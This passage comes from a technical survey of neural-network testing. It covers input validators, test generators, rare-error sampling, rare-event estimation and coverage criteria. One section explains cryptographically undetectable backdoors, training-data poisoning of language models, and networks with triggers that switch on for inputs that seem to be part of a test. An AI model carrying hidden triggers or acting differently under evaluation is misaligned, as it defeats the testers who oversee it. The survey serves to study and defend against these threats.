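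The validators accepted 84% of the images on average, and their verdict matched that of people in 78% of cases. Riccio and Tonella's counts suggest that this is not a good match, although they call it one. People found 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them that often. DAIV agreed with them on 67% and 70%, and SelfOracle on 83% and 76%. On ImageNet both validators accepted every image, and so agreed with people on 87% of them.

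The validators did worst on *DeepXplore*'s handwritten digits. Both accepted all 18 that people found invalid, and of the 75 that people found valid, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. All the digits in MNIST have a black background, so a slightly grey background raises the reconstruction error although a person hardly notices it. An almost blank image is probably easy to rebuild. On ImageNet the autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges that they could rebuild nearly any picture, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks.

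The validators measure how closely an image resembles the training images, while people judge whether they can recognise the object. Neither validator checks whether an image keeps its original label, so both accepted nearly all of the house-number images Sinvad generated.

### How invalid inputs raise coverage

Dola and colleagues used their validator to study how invalid inputs affect coverage scores. They tested eight digit classifiers, four for MNIST and four for SVHN, with three structure-guided generators: *DeepXplore*, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which derives inputs by solving constraints on the neurons. The validator classified an average of 42% of the generated tests as invalid. The rate varied widely with the kind of change. On the MNIST networks, more than 90% of the images with *DeepXplore*'s patches were invalid, compared with less than 1% of those with its altered squares. All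 of DeepConcolic's images were invalid.

They then measured the coverage of the valid and invalid tests separately, using neuron coverage and three finer measures. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. In one network of 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from *DeepXplore* activated 36 neurons (69.2%), and adding the first 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 (80.8%). Invalid inputs to ordinary software mainly exercise the code that checks inputs and handles errors, but in a network they activate the same neurons that process valid images, so coverage can rise without further testing how well the network does its task. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise found that trying to increase neuron coverage can make inputs less natural.

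The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The 72% appears to include every comparison for DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. For the other two generators, the published coverage figures give 38 cases out of 64, or 59%, counting ties. The 42% also depends on a validator that Riccio and Tonella later found too strict with noisy digits. It rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that people considered valid. Some of the extra coverage may therefore have come from images that a person would accept.

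Dola and colleagues also changed *DeepXplore* to search for valid inputs. They added the image's weighted reconstruction probability to the objective that the generator increases by following its gradient. The generator keeps an image only if it causes an error and passes the validator. From the same seeds, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, with equal or higher neuron coverage. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same autoencoder guided the search and checked validity, so any mistakes it makes about validity also affect these gains.

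### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Later generators mostly work in latent space or use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. They can handle more complex photographs than the tools above, but researchers have done only limited checks of their output with people.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, mix the latent vector of a seed with that of an image from another class:

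z = (1 − λ) · z(seed) + λ · z(other)

With λ = 0.2, the new vector lies a fifth of the way towards the other image. ARGUS then replaces the vector with the nearest entries in a learned codebook and decodes the result, which keeps the image close to what the decoder can produce. During training, two extra networks also push the generated images to resemble real ones. If the seed's label is taken as correct, the tested networks misclassified a larger share of the generated images as λ rose. The share was 21% for a digit reader at λ = 0.1 and 63% for an ImageNet classifier at λ = 0.3.

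Ten students rated how similar ARGUS's MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were to the originals on a four-point scale. ARGUS averaged above 3 at every λ, while four generators that change pixels mostly scored below 2. The students did not say which class they saw, so the study doesn't directly measure whether the images kept their labels. The researchers left out ImageNet because judging it would have taken too long. ImageNet had the highest error rates, and its score on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, had fallen to 0.58 at λ = 0.3. Some of the 63% may be images that really had changed class.

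*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents the same team's next tool, LATTE. It also moves a seed towards images of other classes, but no more than halfway, because images moved further came to resemble the other class more than the seed. With the same budget on an ImageNet classifier, LATTE found 6,137 failures, Mimicry, a GAN-based tool, found 5,614, and Sinvad found 942. LATTE's images were also closer to their seeds than its rivals' images were, as measured by a separate image-recognition network. This measure cannot show whether an image has crossed into another class, so Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of instability rather than a definite error.

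A simple setting in a GAN can improve validity. The truncation trick, which Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested, pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

Truncation has no effect at ψ = 1, and smaller values give more typical images. For each setting, the researchers generated 25 MNIST images that changed the classifier's answer. Two people then judged whether each was a valid example of its intended class, so an acceptable image had to be both valid and correctly labelled. The share of acceptable images rose from 44% at ψ = 1 to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 52% to 68% at 0.6. The images also became more alike, with an average perceptual distance on MNIST of 0.152 at ψ = 0.6, compared with 0.194 without truncation. With 25 images per setting,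 the MNIST gain is nine images, so the best value of ψ is uncertain.

Among these newer tools, HyNeA has had the most careful human check of label preservation. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) present it in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. HyNeA starts from an image drawn by a diffusion model and attaches a trainable network to that model. For each test, it trains this network until the image makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, while a penalty keeps the image close to the starting one. The method needs white-box access because the gradient runs from the classifier's output back through the whole drawing process, but it is still output-only testing.

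Twenty people rated ImageNet images from HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool. They saw the original class in 78.7% of HyNeA's images, 46.3% of GIFTbench's and 28.7% of Mimicry's, so about one in five of even HyNeA's reported failures may be false. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, the three tools scored 0.750, 0.438 and 0.388 respectively. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison with GIFTbench is especially uncertain because it supported only two of the ten classes, which left four images to rate, against 20 for each of the other tools.

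*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) judges the network's output against a written requirement instead of the seed's exact label. For example, a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in its lane within 10 metres ahead. A diffusion-based image editor then changes a named feature that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour or the background. The edited image only has to keep the condition in the requirement, so the changes can be larger than a pixel budget would allow. When the editor turned the vehicle ahead green, the driving network broke the requirement in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue.

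This method checks whether the condition still holds, rather than whether the label does. Mozumder and colleagues found that the condition held in 93.4% of tests across their driving, campus-rover and Mars-rover datasets, as judged by classifiers trained for the purpose and, for the Mars images, by a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers themselves inspected only samples, and in the lowest-scoring group they judged that the classifiers had rejected images that did meet the condition. On average, 16.3% of tests exposed a failure. At worst, if these included every test that the condition check rejected, about two fifths of the failures would be false.

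## Why rare and distinct errors escape output-only tests

A test generator can expose an error only by producing an input that triggers it, even if all its images are valid and correctly labelled. In 2017, Pei and colleagues used a comparison with ordinary software to argue that tests made without regard to a network's internals are poor at finding such inputs.

### The magic value and the red nose

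DeepXplore compares a program that fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef with a simplified neural network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron in the network responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network answers "car" whenever both neurons activate strongly, it will mistake a clown's face for a car. Random testing will hardly ever reveal this error, because few pictures contain a red nose.

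The analogy between programs and networks is loose. As Pei and colleagues acknowledge, networks don't have explicit branches as programs do. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks gradually as its activation falls and disappears only at zero, so testers have to choose when to count a neuron as tested. The program also fails as soon as it enters its faulty branch, whereas activating an idle neuron may not cause an error.

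The clown error also depends on a combination of neurons. A photograph of a red car activates the "red" neuron, and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron. These two tests complete a checklist of single neurons, but neither activates both neurons at once. A checklist of pairs would catch the error, but a network with 94,059 neurons, the largest in the *DeepXplore* study, has about 4.4 billion pairs.

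Networks are in one respect easier to test than the analogy suggests, because their scores usually change smoothly. The program's output for 0xdeadbeee doesn't show that the input was a near miss. In a network, reddening the nose in a picture may raise the "car" score step by step before the answer changes, and an output-only search can follow that rise. The argument against output-only testing is therefore strongest for errors that aren't preceded by such a gradual change in the scores.

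### How many tests a rare error needs

If an error occurs with probability p on a random input, one test misses it with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ

An error that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tests, 63% in 100,000 and 95% in about 300,000. In general, a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs with probability p takes about 3/p tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

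After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a network handling a million inputs a day would fail 300 times a day. Testing for rarer errors soon takes a lot of labor, since someone has to judge every output. Judging 300,000 outputs at ten seconds each would take more than 800 hours.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Tests generated from seeds are not independent. A thousand variants of a daytime photograph, for example, provide little evidence about driving at night. The second assumption often fails too. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. Someone in a snowy region may drive in snow on nearly every trip, so an error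 that is rare in testing can be common for them.

### Many failures from one fault

A search guided by outputs can find errors faster than random sampling, but it may keep finding the same one, because the loss rises as much for another example of a known error as for a new kind. In the toy network, attacks from ordinary seeds all cross the same stretch of the decision boundary, the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.4. A thousand seeds could produce a thousand failures there and none in very bright light. Pei and colleagues warn that a search that only maximises the differences between several networks' answers may find many errors with the same root cause, and that high neuron coverage alone may produce few errors.

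Researchers who want to know how many distinct problems a test suite has found therefore count faults. In 2021, Aghababaeyan and colleagues introduced a way to do this by grouping similar failures. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) still use it in *CAFD* because they consider comparisons based on failure rates "highly misleading". They count a fault as found if the test suite contains at least one input from that fault's group.

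A network with more failures can have fewer faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated 85 faults in the digit reader, which had 9,270 failures in its training and test images together. Their 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 had only 2,880 failures, but these formed 187 groups. Some researchers therefore choose tests that differ as much as possible from one another.

Grouping can miss rare errors. It counts only faults that have already caused a failure among the available images, so the clown would be missing from every group. The clustering algorithm also discards images that resemble too few others, so it would probably drop an error that appears only once or twice. It discarded 58 of the 1,215 misclassified test images for the digit reader and 213 of 3,009 for a house-number reader.

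Choosing tests by the network's own uncertainty can also miss errors. DeepGini, a common uncertainty score, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network is evenly split and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note that such methods tend to select inputs near the decision boundary. An error that the network makes with confidence therefore ranks lowest.

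### Lower bounds on what output-only testing can reveal

The sampling formula gives the chance of missing an error, and Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester's estimate of a network's risk must be. The network in this analysis has a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. An input might be a trigger because it shows snow or because it seems to be part of a test. When the switch is off, the network behaves exactly like a safe one, and turning it on changes the average loss, measured from 0 to 1, by L. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use.

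A passive tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution. Consider a safe network and one with the switch. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests is a trigger, so the two networks give identical outputs and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by δL, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. Averaging over the two networks halves this again, which gives

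expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but 1 in 10 inputs in use, and L = 1. The true difference between the networks is then 10 percentage points. After 10,000 tests, the estimate for at least one of them is off by an average of 2.3 points or more.

An adaptive tester can submit any input and choose each one after seeing the earlier outputs. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a hash function, a formula that assigns each input what looks like a random number between 0 and 1. Inputs with a number below ε are triggers. Earlier outputs then give no hint where the next trigger is, and m queries hit one with a probability of at most mε. The bound becomes

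expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 2 in a million, ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound. Triggers scattered evenly over all inputs are as rare in use as in testing, so the tester has little risk to overlook. Srivastava acknowledges this limit. The theorem therefore does not show that adaptive testers must badly underestimate the risk in use.

To obtain a large gap for adaptive testers, Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f from cryptography, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input is a pair (x, π) and is a trigger if f(π) = x. Someone who holds the secret can find the right π for any x, and so can make every input in use a trigger. A tester who guesses pairs at random has practically no chance of finding a trigger.

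This result holds only if the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute f(π), and submit the pair. A white-box tester who located f in the weights could do this, so access to the internals would help here.

All these bounds concern worst cases. They show that such networks are possible, but Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces them.

### What else the white-box tester receives

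Srivastava also gives a theorem in which a white-box tester avoids the passive and adaptive bounds. The comparison is uneven, however, because this tester receives two further advantages. One is a set of samples from actual use. The other is a probe, a small program that reads the network's internals and guesses whether the switch is on. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged, minus 1, so a random guesser scores 0. To estimate the risk within a tolerance t, with a chance η of failing, the theorem asks for

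m ≥ 18/(γ²t²) · ln(12/η)

samples from use and the same number from the test distribution. With γ = 0.5, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and η = 0.05, that is about 158,000 of each.

A tester who can only query the network but has the same samples from use could do far better by running the network on them and averaging the loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, 738 samples are enough for the same tolerance and confidence. The samples therefore remove the obstacle, whether or not the tester has the weights. The probe helps only if the tester cannot judge the network's outputs on those samples, for instance because no oracle exists.

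The theorem also corrects wrongly for the probe's mistakes. If the loss is the same whether the switch is on or off, and the probe flags 60% of triggers and 10% of other inputs, the formula gives 1.6 times the true loss on triggers. Any such correction also requires the probe's error rates, which the tester can't measure without known triggers. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that white-box access alone solves the problem.

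### Backdoors that white-box access does not reveal

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants during training so that they can change a network's output at will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

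Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the network that overrides the normal answer if part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

This is true even if the tester can read the weights. The researchers did not try to hide the signature check, so a white-box tester might notice it and see that its last neuron never activates. But the tester would have to forge a signature to activate that neuron, so a structure-guided search could identify the untested part and still fail to test it.

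Their other constructions hide the backdoor itself. They apply to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training changes only the output layer. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the random weights so that they contain a secret pattern. In the version with cosine activation functions, adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which reverses the answer. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. A similar construction for ReLU networks rests on a different hardness assumption. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data could not detect either backdoor efficiently.

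These networks are much simpler than most in use, which have many layers, all of them trained. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that shrinks the input and that training leaves unchanged. The later layers must neither stretch nor squash differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. The altered and unaltered networks are then so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. However, this backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a distant one with almost the same output, rather than choose a wrong answer.

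Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the earlier lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. A tester of such a network could not prove that anyone had tampered with it, but could still find errors just as serious.

Backdoors planted through the training data are easier to recover. In this attack, called poisoning, the attacker mislabels some training examples so that the network learns the hidden rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that such training is itself a way to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples.

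Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The argument doesn't cover backdoors planted through random numbers or direct changes to the weights. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, so finding the first ones remains a problem.

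### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Rare-event estimation partly solves this sampling problem, because it can estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to occur by chance. One approach splits the event into steps. If a response of 20,000 words is too rare to sample, the tester first finds the longest tenth of responses, then tries inputs similar to the ones that produced them, keeps the longest tenth of the new responses, and so on. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, since 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

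*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare responses occur, using only queries to the model. Its tool, RareTrap, builds random prompts of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the vocabulary of a separate small language model. It then measures a graded property of the response, such as its length or repetitiveness. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 produced at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated 1.3% of these prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the estimate was 0.034%, obtained with 3,700 queries. Random sampling would need about 8,900 queries for a 95% chance of seeing one such response.

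Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, and each time RareTrap's average estimate fell within the direct method's 95% interval. They do not claim accuracy for probabilities too small to check this way. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. For one 9-billion-weight model from Nvidia, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with those from another surrogate. The researchers therefore use the results to compare models on the same prompts, and say that the results do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

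RareTrap does not contradict the lower bounds, because it needs outputs that worsen gradually on the way to the rare event. Response length can worsen this way, but with Srivastava's hashed triggers and the signature backdoor, all inputs outside the trigger set look equally harmless. The method then has no intermediate steps to follow and can find a trigger only by chance.

Other methods use the network's internals. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token when given inputs made of randomly drawn tokens. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

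Importance sampling gave the best results. It uses gradients to find a new input distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 10,000 times as likely in the new distribution as in the original, each rare output it causes counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. The method still requires finding inputs that cause the output.

Activation extrapolation avoids that search. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's output, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined the first part of every sample with the second part of every other. From 65,536 recorded activations, this could produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. They estimated the rare token's probability as the share of these that would lead to it. In their experiments, this method beat random sampling but not importance sampling.

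They give a theoretical case in which the order should reverse: a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. For a signature backdoor, a similarly tiny estimate would be right for random inputs, but someone who holds the key could still trigger the backdoor.

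*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate such probabilities, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. The paper's own method applies the splitting idea to activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with activation extrapolation in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better, since it tended to overestimate.

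Estimates guided by a model's internals can also vary with the settings. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on an event that direct sampling estimated at 9.1 in 100,000. Guided by the third layer's activations, the estimate was 5.0 in 100,000 at one setting and 12.4 in 100,000 at another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different kind of rarity. A model's answers to the same question vary from run to run, and the paper estimates the chance that it gives a harmful one. The method changes the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change as importance sampling does.

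A probability estimated for one set of inputs may be wrong for another. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives every possible input in use at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. Their experiments fall far short of this, since they cover only single next tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent. Activation extrapolation also returns no failing input for developers to examine or add to the training data. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could instead train the network to lower the estimated probability directly.

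## Measuring which parts of a network the tests have exercised

A coverage criterion is a rule for deciding which internal parts or states of a network a test suite has exercised. Testers need one to find the parts their tests have left untried, which can't be learned from an estimate of how often the network fails. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen criteria since 2017. Nearly all are based on the network's activations, but they count different things, such as single neurons, ranges of activation, pairs of neurons or whole paths through the network.

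### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the first criterion, neuron coverage. For a test suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, this share of activated neurons is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" in place of "for at least one x", but this contradicts the paper's own text. Under the printed version, a neuron would have to activate on every test to count as covered, so adding a test could never raise the coverage. Later definitions use "at least one", including the one in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which presents neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage.

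Suppose a network has four neurons. One test gives the activations (0.9, 0, 0.2, 0) and another gives (0.1, 0, 0.8, 0). With a threshold of 0, the first and third neurons count as activated, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.85, only the first neuron counts and coverage is 25%. The second and fourth neurons stay at zero on both tests, so a tester guided by the network's structure would try to activate them next.

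The mathematics does not determine the right threshold. Zero is a natural choice for ReLU neurons, because a neuron at zero has no influence on later layers, but at low thresholds the score can soon reach 100%, after which it cannot guide a search. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a few training inputs can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 training images alone activated every neuron of a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2. A high threshold leaves the score more room to rise, but it counts neurons as untested even when their activations affect the answer.

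Layers can also differ in the range of their activations, so a single threshold may be easy to reach in one layer and almost impossible in another. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations within each layer, separately for each input:

scaled activation = (out − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest activations in that layer. If the four neurons form one layer, the first test becomes (1, 0, 0.22, 0) and the second becomes (0.125, 0, 1, 0). Coverage at a threshold of 0.85 is now 50% instead of 25%. As a side effect, scaling gives the most active neuron in a layer the value 1 however weak its activation is, so almost any input covers at least one neuron per layer.

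### The comparison with code coverage

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage mainly by testing each network on ten random inputs. These inputs always gave 100% line coverage but never more than 34% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75. Neuron coverage was 25.7% to 33.1% for the three digit readers, 2.5% to 3.9% for the steering networks and 0.3% to 1.5% for the ImageNet classifiers.

Network size probably explains much of this spread. After scaling, only a few neurons in a layer come close to the maximum, and ten inputs can cover only a small share of the 94,059 neurons in the largest classifier, a ResNet-50. The neuron count itself depends on which calculations a tool counts as neurons. Yuan and colleagues counted 27,560 in their ImageNet ResNet-50. Coverage percentages from different tools are therefore not directly comparable.

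The experiment shows that neuron coverage can still rise when code coverage cannot, but not that the extra neurons matter. To look for evidence that they do, Pei and colleagues used a digit reader with 268 neurons. They drew 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits, and counted the neurons that both images in a pair activated. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Images of the same digit shared 74.2 of these on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9. Different kinds of input therefore activate different neurons, though more than half of the active neurons are the same even for different digits.

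### Sections, boundaries and the most active neurons

At a threshold of 0, neuron coverage treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 50. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five finer criteria. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. For k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide the range between these two values into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

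KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

Suppose each of the four neurons has a training range of 0 to 1, divided into k = 4 sections. The first neuron's activations, 0.9 and 0.1, fall in the top and bottom sections, and so do the third neuron's. The two idle neurons reach only the bottom section. The tests therefore cover 6 of the 16 sections, or 37.5%. Each input puts a neuron in at most one section, so full coverage takes at least k tests. With k = 1,000, ten tests can cover at most 1% of the sections.

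Two other criteria count neurons that leave their training range:

NBC(T) = (neurons that go above their range + neurons that go below it) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = (neurons that go above their range) / |N|

Neuron boundary coverage is the fraction of all the neurons' upper and lower training bounds that the tests have exceeded, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper bounds. Suppose a network has four neurons and one test raises the first neuron's activation to 1.2, above its training maximum. If no other test has gone outside the training bounds, boundary coverage is 1/8 and strong activation coverage is 1/4. Full boundary coverage is often impossible, since a ReLU neuron that was at zero for some training input cannot go any lower.

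The last two criteria rank neurons within each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Top-k neuron patterns is the number of different combinations of these most active neurons, taken across all layers, that the tests produce. With k = 1, the first neuron is the most active on one of the example's two tests and the third neuron on the other, which gives 50% coverage and two patterns.

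Ma and colleagues measured all five on LeNet-5, a digit classifier, with 10,000 test images, and on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, with 5,000. They then added an equal number of adversarial examples to each set. The table shows the results for examples made with the basic iterative method, which, much like PGD, takes repeated gradient steps within a limit on how much the image may change.

| Criterion | LeNet-5: test images | LeNet-5: adversarial examples added | VGG-19: test images | VGG-19: adversarial examples added |
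|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 71.5% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
| Neuron boundary | 8.6% | 11.6% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Strong neuron activation | 14.9% | 20.2% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Top-1 neuron | 49.3% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 68.1% |
| Top-1 patterns (count) | 1,136 | 1,775 | 4,999 | 9,989 |

Ma and colleagues took the increases as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the adversarial examples also doubled the number of inputs, and extra inputs of any kind tend to raise these scores. The extra inputs alone could explain the rise in top-1 neuron coverage. They are unlikely to explain the rise in boundary coverage on VGG-19 to 2.6 times its earlier value, so these adversarial examples do seem to push neurons beyond their training range. Examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the same score only from 2.8% to 2.9%. The pattern count on VGG-19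 is almost uninformative because nearly every image produced its own pattern.

### Pairs and larger combinations

A neuron affects the answer only through the neurons in later layers. To test these connections, Sun and colleagues adapted a criterion from avionics software, modified condition/decision coverage. If a program makes the decision "((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)", the tester must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. The values a = 5, b = 1, c = 1 make the decision true, and lowering a to 2 makes it false, which shows this for the first condition.

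In a network, Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, is the share of such pairs that the test suite covers. Two tests cover a pair if three things happen between them:

- the earlier neuron switches between active and inactive;
- every other neuron in its layer stays as it was;
- the later neuron switches too.

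In one of their examples, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) changes the sum in one neuron from 0.4 to −1, which switches it off. The two other neurons in that layer do not switch. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14 and also switches off, so the two inputs cover this pair of neurons. Three variants of the criterion accept a large change in activation in place of one or both switches.

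Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because the later neuron in every covered pair is active on one of the two tests. The reverse is not true. Tests can still reach high sign-sign coverage in small networks. Sun and colleagues built tests that covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs in ten networks that read digits.

Even full coverage of these pairs could miss the clown that the network in *DeepXplore*'s example takes for a car. The "red" neuron has to switch while the "nose" neuron stays the same, but the "nose" neuron can be inactive throughout. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) instead uses triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. Its criterion, 2-way coverage, requires any two neurons in a triplet to show all four combinations of active and inactive, so a suite with full coverage would have to include an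 input that activates "nose" and "red" together. But two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 495,000 triplets, and in the paper's preliminary experiment, 550 tests generated for this criterion reached only 31% coverage.

The strictest version, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, counts every combination of active and inactive neurons in the whole network. The toy network's two hidden neurons have four combinations, but only three can occur. The second neuron is active only when the readings add up to more than 1.5, which requires x₁ to be above 0.5, and the first neuron is then always active. A tester who did not know this would search for the fourth combination without finding it. A network with 52 ReLU neurons has up to 4.5 quadrillion combinations, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that full safety coverage is NP-hard to achieve, meaning that no known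 method does it efficiently for large networks.

A later criterion, causal coverage, also deals with the links between neurons. It uses statistical tests of independence to identify causal relationships between them, according to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

### Decision paths

Xie, Li and colleagues object in *NPC* (2022) that nobody knows how an activated neuron relates to the network's decision. Earlier work, such as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had also reported evidence against the existing criteria. Their alternative, neuron path coverage, counts only the neurons that contributed most to an answer.

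Xie and colleagues find these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the winning class and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions. It then repeats the division layer by layer back to the input, so that the shares in each layer add up to the score. The critical neurons in a layer are those with the largest positive shares, added from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds a fraction α of the score. If the score is 10, the shares are 5, 4, 2 and −1, and α = 0.8, the first two neurons are critical because their shares add up to 9, which exceeds the threshold of 8. The critical neurons of all layers form the critical decision path for that input.

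The researchers checked the paths by setting some neurons' activations to zero. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, with α = 0.8, a path contained 13.3% of the neurons in a layer on average. Zeroing the path changed the answer for every training image, while zeroing all the other neurons changed it for only 1.5% of them. The paths were much less selective on an ImageNet network of the same type, where they contained 51.9% of each layer's neurons and zeroing the other neurons still changed 13.9% of the answers.

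Every input could have its own path, so Xie and colleagues group the training images of each class into clusters with similar paths and merge each cluster into one abstract path. For a new test, they compare its path with the abstract paths of the predicted class, one layer at a time. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons the two paths have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

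J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals, called buckets. Structure-based coverage is then

SNPC(T) = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × m)

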